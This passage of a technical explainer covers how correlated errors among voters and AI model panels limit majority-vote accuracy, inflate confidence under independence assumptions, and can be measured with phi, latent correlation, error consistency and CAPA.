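A cleverer way of counting the votes does not remove the floor. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same limit for the best possible rule, which picks whichever answer is more probable given all the votes. They assume that true and false statements are equally common and that the voters' error patterns are the same for both. If 70% of a huge panel says "yes", either the claim is true and 70% are right, or it is false and only 30% are. With p above one half, the first is more probable, so the best rule follows the majority. Li and Hai prove that every rule that uses only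 the votes has a positive floor, provided ρ is positive for both true and false claims.

The size of the floor depends on the assumption that the shared factor is normal. The voters who find one item in five hard have a floor of 20%, while a one-factor model with the same p and r has a floor of about 15%. The voters' accuracy and the correlation between each pair are therefore not enough to determine how accurate a majority will be.

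### Three voters whose errors are independent in every pair

The same problem arises in a panel of three. Let c be the probability that a given pair of voters are both right, the same for every pair, and let t be the probability that all three are right. Adding up the three pairs gives 3c, which counts the cases with exactly two right votes once and the cases with three right votes three times. Subtracting 2t corrects for this:

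P(majority right) = 3c − 2t.

Suppose each of three voters is right with probability 0.7 and every pair is independent, so the probability c that both voters in a pair are right is 0.49. The majority is then right with probability 1.47 − 2t, where t, the probability that all three are right, can still vary. The probability that only a particular voter is right is 0.7 − 2 × 0.49 + t, which cannot be negative, so t is at least 0.28. The probability that nobody is right is 1 − 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.49 − t, which also cannot be negative, so t is at most 0.37.

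| Panel | All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Full independence, t = 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 0.027 | 0.784 |
| t = 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 |

Checking every pair of votes would reveal no correlation in any of these panels. All three panels average 0.9 wrong votes per item, and two wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong. In the panel at t = 0.28, wrong votes occur either alone, which leaves the majority correct, or three at a time, when two would have been enough to make it wrong. The panel at t = 0.37 never has all three votes wrong, but it is the least accurate of the three panels because its wrong votes occur either alone or two at a time.

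The range of possible majority accuracy is even wider when the known correlation is positive. If each pair has r = 0.2, then c is 0.532, and a majority of three voters can be right anywhere from 60% to 87% of the time, so it may be much more accurate than a single voter or clearly less accurate.

### Separating the pairs from the rest

The statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur published an expansion in 1961 that separates the effect of pairs from the effect of larger groups of voters. Kaniovski (2008) applies it to juries in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Let vᵢ now be 1 if voter i is right and 0 if not, and standardise it as zᵢ = (vᵢ − pᵢ)/√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). The probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes is then

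P(v₁, …, vₙ) = (probability under independence) × (1 + Σ rᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ + Σ rᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖ + … + r₁₂…ₙ z₁z₂…zₙ).

The first sum runs over pairs, the second over triples, and so on up to the whole panel. Each coefficient is the average of the corresponding product of z's. For a pair, this is the ordinary correlation. For a larger group, it is a higher-order correlation, which measures dependence that the smaller groups do not account for. The expansion is exact, but it needs 2ⁿ − n − 1 coefficients. With nine voters there are 502, and only 36 of them are for pairs.

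For three voters with equal competence, equal pairwise correlations r and third-order correlation s, the expansion reduces to

P(majority right) = (value under independence) − 3pq(2p − 1)r − 2(pq)^(3/2) s, where q = 1 − p.

In the table, r is zero throughout, and s runs from −0.65 in the best panel to 0.28 in the worst. At p = 0.7, an r of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and an s of 0.1 lowers it by 1.9. Ignoring the three-way correlation can therefore be nearly as serious an error as ignoring the pairwise correlations.

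Analysts rarely have enough votes to estimate all these coefficients, so they have to assume something about the higher-order ones. Kaniovski's first theorem sets them all to zero. For an odd number of equally competent voters, positive correlation then lowers the accuracy of the majority and negative correlation raises it:

P(majority right) = (value under independence) − r × n(n − 1)(p − ½) × C(n − 2, (n − 1)/2) × (pq)^((n−1)/2).

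If each voter is right with probability p = 0.7 and any two votes have correlation r = 0.1, a majority vote of nine is right 80.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% if the votes were independent. With r = 0.4, a majority vote of three is right 68.3% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. Kaniovski shows that enlarging a positively correlated jury can lower its accuracy at first but raises it once the jury is large enough.

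This last result applies to large juries only when their votes are weakly correlated. If the higher-order correlations are all zero, r cannot exceed 2/(n − 1), because a larger r would make the formula assign negative probabilities to some patterns of votes. For nine voters at p = 0.8, the limit is about 0.21, well below the 0.37 that corresponds to a latent correlation of 0.6. Nine voters with correlations that strong must also have higher-order correlations, so a formula that uses only pairwise correlations cannot describe their votes.

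Kaniovski's second theorem assumes that the votes follow the distribution closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences in probability, among those with the given p and r. (The formula for this distribution is valid only while all the probabilities it produces are nonnegative.) Under this assumption, correlation makes the votes more lopsided but has no effect on the accuracy of the majority. With three voters at p = 0.7 and r = 0.2, the probability that all three are right rises from 0.343 to 0.406, and the probability that exactly two are right falls from 0.441 to 0.378, so the sum remains 0.784. The first theorem gives 0.734 for the same p and r. The difference of five percentage points comes entirely from what each theorem assumes about the joint distribution of the three votes, which p and r don't fully determine.

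### When a large panel still finds the truth

In Philip Boland's opinion-leader model, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, every voter, including the leader, is right with probability p, and each of the others copies the leader with probability f. If f is below 1 − 1/(2p), or about 29% for p = 0.7, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the panel grows. Above that threshold, a large panel is right exactly when the leader is, so it is no more accurate than a single voter.

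Just below the threshold, the improvement requires a very large panel. If p is 0.7 and voters copy the leader a quarter of the time, each voter is right with probability 0.525 when the leader is wrong, so it takes about 1,100 voters to outvote a mistaken leader 95% of the time.

In *To Lead or to be Led*, Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024) extend the opinion-leader theorem to voters with different levels of competence and bound the number of voters needed. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) treats the leader as a source of information and argues that the jury theorem can fail precisely when the leader's opinions are reliable. That fits Boland's arithmetic if voters defer more often to a leader they have reason to trust, because the threshold depends on how often they defer. But an influential leader does not always destroy independence, as Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence,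 and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. For example, if the leader's view were the same on all items with the same truth, copying it would add no correlation once the truth is fixed.

Other results set conditions on the average correlation without describing how it arises. In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that the jury theorem holds if the average correlation stays below a certain bound, and Kaniovski notes that this bound falls as the jury grows. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010) uses Chebyshev's inequality to prove that the majority's accuracy approaches 1 if, as the jury grows, average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and the variance of the share of right votes goes to zero. For equally competent voters, the variance formula shows that this variance goes to zero when the average correlation does. Pivato uses a similar condition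 on average covariance.

The average correlation between voters can approach zero even if some voters are copies of each other. Suppose a panel of n voters consists of groups of ten identical voters, and different groups vote independently. The average correlation is 9/(n − 1), which approaches zero as the number of groups grows, so the theorem still applies. But if the panel has only three groups and grows by adding copies to each equally, the average correlation approaches one third. At p = 0.7, the majority's accuracy then stays at 78.4%, the same as for three independent voters. Adding models to a panel can have either effect, depending on whether the new models make new mistakes or repeat those of existing models.

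The average correlation does not have to vanish for the majority to be right, because the share of right votes only has to exceed one half and can vary freely above that. Peleg and Zamir give a complete answer for exchangeable voters, meaning voters whose order makes no difference to the probabilities. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an unlimited sequence of such voters behaves as if they were independent given some hidden quantity, which Peleg and Zamir interpret as the public information about the case. The majority therefore approaches certainty under exactly the same condition as when votes are independent given the problem, namely that competence is practically always above one half.

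For voters who need not be exchangeable, Peleg and Zamir prove a limit on how much variance can remain. If a very large majority is almost always right, the share of right votes lies almost always between ½ and 1. A quantity confined to that range, with average p, has the greatest variance when it takes only the two extreme values, and this variance is (p − ½)(1 − p). The lasting variance cannot exceed that. With equal competence it is r × p(1 − p), so a lasting average correlation can be at most

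r ≤ 1 − 1/(2p).

The cap on correlation is 0.17 at p = 0.6, 0.29 at p = 0.7 and 0.375 at p = 0.8. Boland's threshold has the same values but applies to f, the probability that a voter copies the leader. Two of Boland's voters share a source only if both copy the leader, which happens with probability f², so their correlation is f². At p = 0.7, copying reaches Boland's threshold when f is about 0.29, which makes the correlation only about 0.08.

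Staying under the cap does not guarantee success, and Peleg and Zamir construct distributions below it for which the theorem fails. The failure may be large or small. In each of the following panels the voters are right 70% of the time, and pairs have a correlation of about 0.14, half the cap:

| Source of the correlation | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|
| Each voter copies an opinion leader 38% of the time | 70% |
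| One shared normal factor, with a latent correlation of about 0.24 | 86% |
| On one item in seven, all voters give the same answer; on the rest they vote independently | 96% |
| Competence is 0.6 on three quarters of items and 1 on the rest | 100% |

In the last panel, competence varies from item to item but never drops below one half, so a large majority is right on every item. Contrary to a common claim, the jury theorem therefore does not require independence, or even that correlations die out. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give another family of examples. If slightly more than half of the panel is always right, the majority is right however the remaining votes are correlated. Such examples offer little reassurance in practice, because they rule out items that most of the panel gets wrong.

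### Negative dependence

Correlation can also make a majority more accurate than independent votes would. Suppose nine voters are each right two thirds of the time, and on every item exactly six of them are right, with each set of six equally likely. The majority is then always right, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would have a correct majority 85.5% of the time. The correlation between any two voters is only −0.125, which means that when one is wrong, the other is slightly more likely to be right.

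In large panels, negative dependence between votes does not undermine the Condorcet jury theorem. By a corollary of Peleg and Zamir's general condition, the theorem holds whenever the covariances sum to zero or less and average competence does not approach one half too quickly. In small panels, negative pairwise correlation can still lower the majority's accuracy. With three voters, p = 0.7 and r = −0.05, the majority can be right only 76% of the time if wrong votes come mostly in twos, compared with 78.4% if the voters are independent.

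Strong negative correlation is also impossible in a large panel. The variance of the share of correct votes cannot be negative, so the average correlation among n equally competent voters is at least −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −0.5 for three voters, −0.125 for nine, and about −0.01 for a hundred.

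## What goes wrong when a system computes its confidence as if votes were independent?

A system can use votes to compute a probability as well as to choose an answer. For example, the company that checks medical claims might accept any claim that is at least 95% likely to be true given its nine models' votes, and send the rest to a pharmacist. If it computes this probability as if the votes were independent given the truth, the probability can be badly wrong even when the answers are right as often as they would be with independent votes.

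### From Bayes' theorem to a weighted vote

Let Y = 1 mean that a claim is true, and let π again be the share of true claims. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of truth after the votes are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio:

P(Y = 1 | votes)/P(Y = 0 | votes) = π/(1 − π) × P(votes | Y = 1)/P(votes | Y = 0).

If the factorisation holds, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per voter. A voter with sensitivity α and specificity β contributes α/(1 − β) by voting "yes" and (1 − α)/β by voting "no". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

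log-odds of truth = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σ log(αᵢ/(1 − βᵢ)) over "yes" voters + Σ log((1 − αᵢ)/βᵢ) over "no" voters.

If voter i switches from "no" to "yes", the log-odds change by

wᵢ = log(αᵢ/(1 − βᵢ)) − log((1 − αᵢ)/βᵢ) = log[αᵢβᵢ/((1 − αᵢ)(1 − βᵢ))].

This factorised rule is therefore a weighted majority vote. It adds up the weights of the "yes" voters and accepts the claim if the total exceeds a threshold, which depends on the prior and the error rates. A voter with α + β = 1 votes "yes" equally often whether the claim is true or false, so its weight is zero. If α + β is below 1, the weight is negative and a "yes" vote counts against the claim.

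A model's "yes" and "no" votes can differ in strength as evidence. If a model votes "yes" on 90% of true claims and "no" on 60% of false ones, its "yes" multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and its "no" divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The "no" is stronger because the model rarely rejects a true claim.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding weight for questions with K possible answers. They shuffle the answer labels at random so that each wrong label is equally likely, which gives a model with accuracy x the weight log[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)]. The rule reduces to a plurality vote when all the models are equally accurate, but otherwise a strong model can outweigh several weak ones. On yes/no questions, a model that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, which is more than the combined weight of two models that are right 80%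 of the time (2.77) but less than that of three (4.16).

A system can estimate the models' error rates from items with known answers or, under further assumptions, without them. If those rates are correct and the votes are independent given the truth, the computed probability that an answer is true is exactly its probability given the votes, and choosing the more probable answer gives the lowest error rate of any rule that uses only the votes. If the votes are not independent given the truth, neither result is guaranteed.

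### Counting the same vote twice

Suppose judges A, B and C are each right on 80% of true claims and 80% of false claims, and half of the claims are true. A and B vote independently given the truth, but C always copies A. The factorised rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for each "yes" and divides them by 4 for each "no", so it counts A's vote twice because C repeats it.

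| Votes of A, B and C | Share of items | Factorised rule's probability for the majority answer | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 68% | 64/65 = 98.5% | 16/17 = 94.1% |
| A and C disagree with B | 32% | 4/5 = 80% | 1/2 = 50% |

When A and C say "yes" and B says "no", the evidence amounts to one vote on each side, so the claim is as likely to be false as true. The factorised rule still gives it an 80% probability of being true. A company that accepted claims with a probability above 75% would accept all of these, although half are false.

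The duplicate does not reduce accuracy. The majority always agrees with A and is right 80% of the time, and no other rule could do better with these votes. But the factorised rule's average confidence is 92.6%, 12.6 percentage points too high, and checking accuracy alone would not reveal this error. With nine copies of one judge, accuracy would still be 80%, but the rule would compute odds of 4⁹ to 1, a confidence of 99.9996%.

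Overconfidence of this size also occurs in practice. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a panel of language models that learns each model's weight from unlabelled answers. On average, the panel gave its chosen answer a probability of 99.1%, but the answer was right only 76.9% of the time. The models gave the same wrong answer more often than independence predicts, which would contribute to this gap. The panel also uses each model's own probabilities for the possible answers, and overconfidence in those could contribute too. Extending the method to allow for correlated errors slightly reduced accuracy.

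### Correct error rates, wrong answer

A factorised rule can also choose the wrong answer, even if it has every judge's exact error rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues show this with the three judges from the first section. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, and judge 2 tends to vote the other way. The labels 0 and 1 are equally common. The middle columns give the paper's probabilities for each pattern of votes, and the last two columns follow from these by Bayes' theorem.

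| Votes of judges 1, 2, 3 | Probability if Y = 0 | Probability if Y = 1 | Correct P(Y = 1) | Factorised P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.0018 | 0.3196 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.0603 | 0.0202 | 0.251 | 0.583 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.0180 | 0.3796 | 0.955 | >0.999 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 | 0.038 | 0.968 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0428 | 0.993 | 0.877 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9099 | 0.2342 | 0.205 | 0.048 |
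| 1, 1, 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.942 | 0.994 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.524 |

When the judges vote 0, 1, 1, the factorised rule gives label 1 a probability of 0.968, but the correct probability is 0.038. The main reason is judge 2, who votes 1 on 38% of items with label 1 and only 3% of items with label 0. Taken alone, a vote of 1 from judge 2 is strong evidence for label 1, so the factorised rule multiplies the odds of label 1 by about 22 when judge 2 switches from 0 to 1. But judge 2 rarely votes 1 unless both of the others vote 0, so the vote mostly gives information about the other votes, which the system already has. With those votes held fixed, the switch divides the odds of label 1 by about 8, so judge 2's weight should be negative, but the factorised rule makes it positive.

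The example is extreme. Judges 1 and 3 are worse than chance, since they vote 1 on more than 90% of the items with label 0 and on less than 30% of those with label 1, and the pattern 0, 1, 1 occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all items, the factorised rule is wrong 16.2% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best possible rule. Most of the difference comes from the pattern 0, 0, 1.

### Dependence as evidence

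The pattern of agreement among voters can be evidence about the truth. The voters described earlier are right with probability 0.9 on 80% of items and 0.3 on the rest. If 25 of them split 18 to 7, the factorised rule uses their average accuracy of 78% and gives odds of more than a million to one in favour of the majority answer. But such a split is unusual on an easy item, where about 22 or 23 of the 25 normally agree on the right answer, and common on a hard item, where about 17 or 18 agree on the wrong one. The majority answer therefore has only a 14% chance of being right. If half of the claims are true, the best rule accepts the majority answer when at least 20 voters agree and chooses the opposite answer otherwise. It is wrong on 7% of items, compared with 20% for the factorised rule.

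These voters could be repeated samples of one model. Ai and colleagues conclude that plain majority voting is optimal for such samples because they all have the same accuracy. But their conclusion requires the samples to be independent given the truth, and they usually aren't.

Dependence can also differ between true and false claims. Balasubramanian and colleagues represent it with an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets. For each state, the model has a number for each judge's tendency to vote 1 and a number for each pair's tendency to vote 1 together. With votes written as 0 or 1, the correct log-odds have the form

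log-odds of truth = constant + Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs and bᵢⱼ is the difference between the pair's numbers in the two states. If the pairs behave the same way in both states, every bᵢⱼ is zero, and the best rule is again a weighted vote. Its weights can still differ greatly from the factorised ones, as they do for judge 2. If the pairs behave differently, the best rule also depends on which judges vote 1 together, and no weighted vote may be able to match it.

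Their first separation theorem takes this to an extreme. Let M be the share of "yes" votes minus the share of "no" votes, and suppose that in state y a pattern of n votes has a probability proportional to

exp(β_y × n × M²/2).

Here β_y measures how strongly the judges tend to agree (it is not the specificity β). If β₀ is below 1, large panels split almost evenly on false claims. If β₁ is above 1, their votes on true claims are lopsided, with M close to either m or −m, where m is the positive solution of m = tanh(β₁m). For β₁ = 1.5, m is 0.86, so about 93% of the judges vote the same way, and the majority is equally likely to vote "yes" or "no".

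Each judge votes "yes" half the time in both states, so a single vote carries no information about the truth. The factorised rule therefore ignores the votes and chooses the more common state, with an error rate of min(π, 1 − π) however large the panel is. But a rule that accepts a claim when M² exceeds a threshold between 0 and m² has an error rate that approaches zero as the panel grows.

The second theorem shows that judges who are each better than chance do not prevent this. For example, its assumptions allow the following behaviour in a very large panel:

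- On false claims, 30% of the judges say "yes".
- On four-fifths of the true claims, 93% say "yes".
- On the remaining fifth of the true claims, 7% say "yes".

Each judge is right on 70% of the false claims and about 76% of the true ones. The factorised rule treats a 7% "yes" vote as overwhelming evidence that the claim is false, so it rejects a fifth of the true claims. The best rule accepts a claim when the "yes" vote is close to either 93% or 7%, and its error approaches zero. In general, the factorised rule's error approaches π(1 − s), where s is the share of true claims on which the large majority says "yes".

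These theorems show how badly a factorised rule can do, but they don't measure its typical performance. The better rule requires knowing the dependence in advance, and in the example it accepts claims that 93% of the judges reject. If a system is mistaken about the dependence, such a rule could do worse than the factorised one. But the theorems do show that even a very large panel doesn't guarantee that the independence assumption is harmless.

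A third theorem covers the more familiar case of a shared factor, such as difficulty, that affects all judges on an item. Suppose the log-odds that a judge is right on an item follow a normal distribution across items, with mean 1 and variance 2, and are the same for all judges. Each judge is then right about two-thirds of the time. For a very large panel, Balasubramanian and colleagues' formula reduces to

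odds of truth = prior odds × (share of "yes" votes)/(share of "no" votes).

If one claim in ten is true and 70% of the judges say "yes", the odds are 1/9 × 7/3, and the claim has a 21% chance of being true. The factorised rule instead gives a probability that approaches 100% as the panel grows, because it counts each additional judge as new evidence. The prior therefore loses all influence, although it should matter however many judges vote. With a very large panel, the rule accepts a claim once more than half the judges say "yes", but the correct threshold is 90%.

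When true and false claims are equally common, the correct threshold is also one half. The two rules then give the same answers, and only the factorised rule's confidence is wrong. This agrees with Turkmen and colleagues' result that the majority is the best guide in a similar model.

### When complete agreement is less convincing

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, and n voters are independent given the truth and each right with probability p, a unanimous panel is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ). Sasahara and colleagues point out that users cannot tell from the votes whether a unanimous panel is right, and that correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more common than this formula implies.

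The nine models that read the same retrieved document are each wrong on 17% of claims overall, but on 80% of claims with a misleading document. Using the 17% figure, the formula gives a chance of about one in 1.6 million that a unanimous panel is wrong. The actual chance is 3.7%, or about one in 27, because nearly all of the unanimous mistakes come from misleading documents.

In this case, unanimity is still more convincing in larger panels, though far less so than the formula implies. In other cases, it can become less convincing as more voters agree. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrate this with a police line-up. They assume that half of all suspects are guilty and, based on an earlier experiment, that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time. An innocent suspect in a line-up of six is identified about 13% of the time. But in their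 example, 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and each witness to a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

| Witnesses, all identifying the suspect | Probability of guilt if no line-up is biased | Probability of guilt if 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 58.5% |
| 13 | >99.9% | 51.9% |

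If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Ten witnesses would all pick the suspect in 35% of biased line-ups, but in only 0.14% of fair line-ups with a guilty suspect. So when all ten pick the suspect, the probability that the line-up was biased is about 83%, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 were biased, ten unanimous witnesses would be weaker evidence than three.

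A response on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objects that the paper contains no data on actual line-ups, and warns against assuming that such results apply to particular real cases. The 1% and 90% are assumptions, and the decline towards 50% depends on biased line-ups being completely uninformative. Gunn and colleagues note in another example that if the flawed test still discriminates a little, confidence first falls and then rises again as results accumulate.

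For the nine models, whether unanimity becomes less convincing as more models are added depends on how often a misleading document makes each model wrong. If it did so 95% of the time instead of 80%, a unanimous answer would be right 88% of the time with three models, 85% with nine and 70% with 25. Each model would be more likely to be wrong with a misleading document (95%) than right with a sound one (90%), so agreement among more models would be stronger evidence of a misleading document. By contrast, the 25 voters with easy and hard items agree more on easy items, so a unanimous vote is right 99.95% of the time, and an 18–7 split is the result to distrust.

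### Correlation neglect in people

A system may display all the votes and leave the user to combine them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for correlated information when they know exactly how it arises. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers produced independent, unbiased signals. One group saw all four, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the first signal and its average with each of the others, which in this example gives 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

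Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows the first signal can recover the other three from the averages. The rational estimate in the example is the average of the four signals, 7.75. Someone who ignores the correlation and averages the four messages gets 9.88, because this counts the 12 several times.

On a scale from 0 (the rational estimate) to 1 (complete neglect of the correlation), the median participant scored 0.68 with correlated messages and 0.05 with independent ones. Most people scored close to 0 or 1, and those who neglected the correlation typically averaged the messages. Higher payments made little difference, with a median of 0.65. The participants had answered control questions about how the messages arose, so they were not simply uninformed.

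Most of them could also do the arithmetic. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median score with correlated information fell to 0.00 when there were only two messages. Neglect increased again when participants saw more messages, even though they needed no additional calculations. When the same people saw both the correlated and the independent versions, most gave rational estimates. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people mainly have trouble noticing the correlation and thinking it through.

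The experiment used numerical estimates, so its scores do not predict how far people would overrate agreement among AI models. But its participants knew the source of every message, whereas people who consult several models rarely know what training data or documents the models share. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated potentially misleading, correlated signals as independent. So showing users the separate votes does not by itself prevent double counting.

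## How is dependence measured when the right answers are known?

Anyone who knows the right answers to a set of items can measure dependence by counting how often several models are wrong on the same item, and comparing that count with what independent models would produce. The procedure has five steps:

1. Separate the items by their true answer.
2. Within each group, count how often each combination of votes occurs.
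3. Multiply the models' separate rates to get the counts that independence given the truth predicts.
4. Test whether the actual counts differ from the predicted ones by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat the comparison among items of similar difficulty, to find out how much of the dependence comes from difficulty.

A tester can know the right answers by planting faults in computer programs. Li and Hai did this for one of their tasks by altering working programs and confirming that they then failed an official test. Suppose two models check a set of programs, 200 of which are faulty. Model A catches 160 of the faults, model B catches 150, and 135 are caught by both. The numbers in brackets are the counts that independence predicts.

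| | B catches the fault | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches the fault | 135 (120) | 25 (40) | 160 |
| A misses it | 15 (30) | 25 (10) | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Model A misses 20% of the 200 faults and model B misses 25%. If their misses were independent, they would have 200 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 10 in common, but they have 25. With the row and column totals of the two-by-two table fixed, one cell determines the other three, so every cell differs by 15 from its expected count under independence.

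The usual test adds up (actual − predicted)²/predicted over the four cells:

χ² = 15²/120 + 15²/40 + 15²/30 + 15²/10 = 37.5.

If the models were independent, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples and reach 37.5 in about one in a billion. The two models' votes on faulty programs are therefore almost certainly dependent. But chi-squared does not measure how strong the dependence is, because it also grows with the number of items. It would be 375 for 2,000 programs with the same proportions.

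### Measures for a pair of models

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two models' errors. If both models catch a programs, both miss d, and they split on the other b and c, then

phi = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For A and B, phi is (135 × 25 − 25 × 15)/√(160 × 40 × 150 × 50) = 0.433. Phi is the r in the formula for the variance of the share of right votes, so it is the natural choice for studying how much averaging reduces random error.

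Phi can mislead because its range depends on the error rates. A misses only 40 faults, so the two models can share at most 40 misses, and phi cannot exceed 0.87. If one model missed 5% of the faults and the other 30%, the maximum would be 0.35, reached when the weaker model missed every fault that the stronger one missed. Phi can therefore be low between a strong and a weak model even when their errors overlap as much as possible.

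The latent correlation avoids this limit. Like the one-factor model, it assumes that a model misses a fault when a hidden, normally distributed score exceeds a cut-off set by the model's error rate. The latent correlation is the correlation between the two models' scores at which both exceed their cut-offs on 25 of the 200 programs, here about 0.67.

Any table with four nonzero cells fits some latent correlation, so one cannot test the assumption of normal scores with only two models' votes. The method also fails when one model in a pair approves or rejects nearly everything. If B caught every fault, for example, every correlation would fit equally well. Li and Hai could not estimate the latent correlation for such pairs and left them out of their averages. Estimating the correlations pair by pair can also produce a matrix that no set of scores could have, and Li and Hai often had to replace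 the estimated matrix with a nearby possible one.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It starts from the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, here (135 + 25)/200 = 0.80. Independent models with the same accuracy would match on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Error consistency is the excess divided by the largest excess possible if the models matched on every item:

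(0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.43.

It equals phi when the two error rates are equal, and otherwise lies closer to zero. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give it a simple interpretation for models of equal accuracy. If one model copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently, error consistency is that probability. (A high value is not evidence of copying, since shared difficulty can produce the same table.)

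| Measure | Value for A and B | Possible range at their error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.433 | −0.29 to 0.87 |
| Latent correlation | about 0.67 | −1 to 1 |
| Error consistency | 0.43 | −0.29 to 0.86 |

Unequal accuracy limits how high error consistency can be, too. Klein and colleagues also prove that error consistency is zero if exactly one of the two models makes no errors, and undefined if neither makes any. A value near zero may therefore mean that the models fail independently, or only that one of them rarely fails.

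### Models that give the same wrong answer

When a question has more than two options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions both get wrong. If a question has k options and each model picks a wrong one at random, the chance that they agree is 1/(k − 1), or one third for four options. When the number of options varies, the paper averages 1/(k − 1) over the questions. On one leaderboard, where questions had three to ten options and most had ten, this average was 0.127. With yes/no votes, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the measure is always 1 and can't show whether their errors are dependent.

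The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models could fail on the same items far more often than independent models would, but if their wrong answers were spread at random, the agreement rate would still be at the chance level.

The baseline of 1/(k − 1) is too low if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of wrong answers, two models that err independently would pick the same one 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how tempting each wrong option is from the answers of every model except the two under test. Agreement above this baseline shows that the two models share something that the rest do not. But if every model learned the same mistake, the baseline already includes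 it, and the comparison won't reveal it. That mistake would still harm a plurality vote, so 1/(k − 1) is the better baseline for judging the panel as a whole.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that combines both kinds of overlap, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the probability pⱼ(o) that model j gives to each option o, and the average probability p̄ⱼ that it gives to the right option:

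CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where

c_obs = average over items of Σₒ p₁(o) × p₂(o),

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average over items of 1/(k − 1).

Here c_obs is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its probabilities. c_exp is how often they would agree if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. When only the answers are available, each model's chosen option gets probability 1, and CAPA reduces to error consistency on yes/no questions.

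Suppose A and B pick which of four functions contains the fault, and are right and wrong on the same programs as before. Then c_exp is 0.6 + 0.05/3 = 0.617. CAPA is 0.48 if they pick the same wrong function in all 25 of their joint errors, 0.35 if they do so in 15, and 0.15 if they never do. Error consistency is 0.43 in all three cases because it counts two different wrong answers as a match.

CAPA assumes, like the simple chance level, that wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Because it uses probabilities, it can also hide dependence in a system that counts only each model's top answer. Take two identical copies of a model that answers two-option questions and gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 80% of items and 0.4 on the rest. Their top answers are always the same, so their error consistency is 1. But c_obs is 0.520 and c_exp is 0.507, which makes CAPA about 0.03.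 That value is a fair measure of the dependence between answers drawn at random from the two models, but not between their top answers.

### Measures for a whole panel

The effective number of votes in a panel of n models is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average pairwise phi. A and B together have 2/1.433 = 1.4 effective votes, and nine models with the same average phi would have 2.0.

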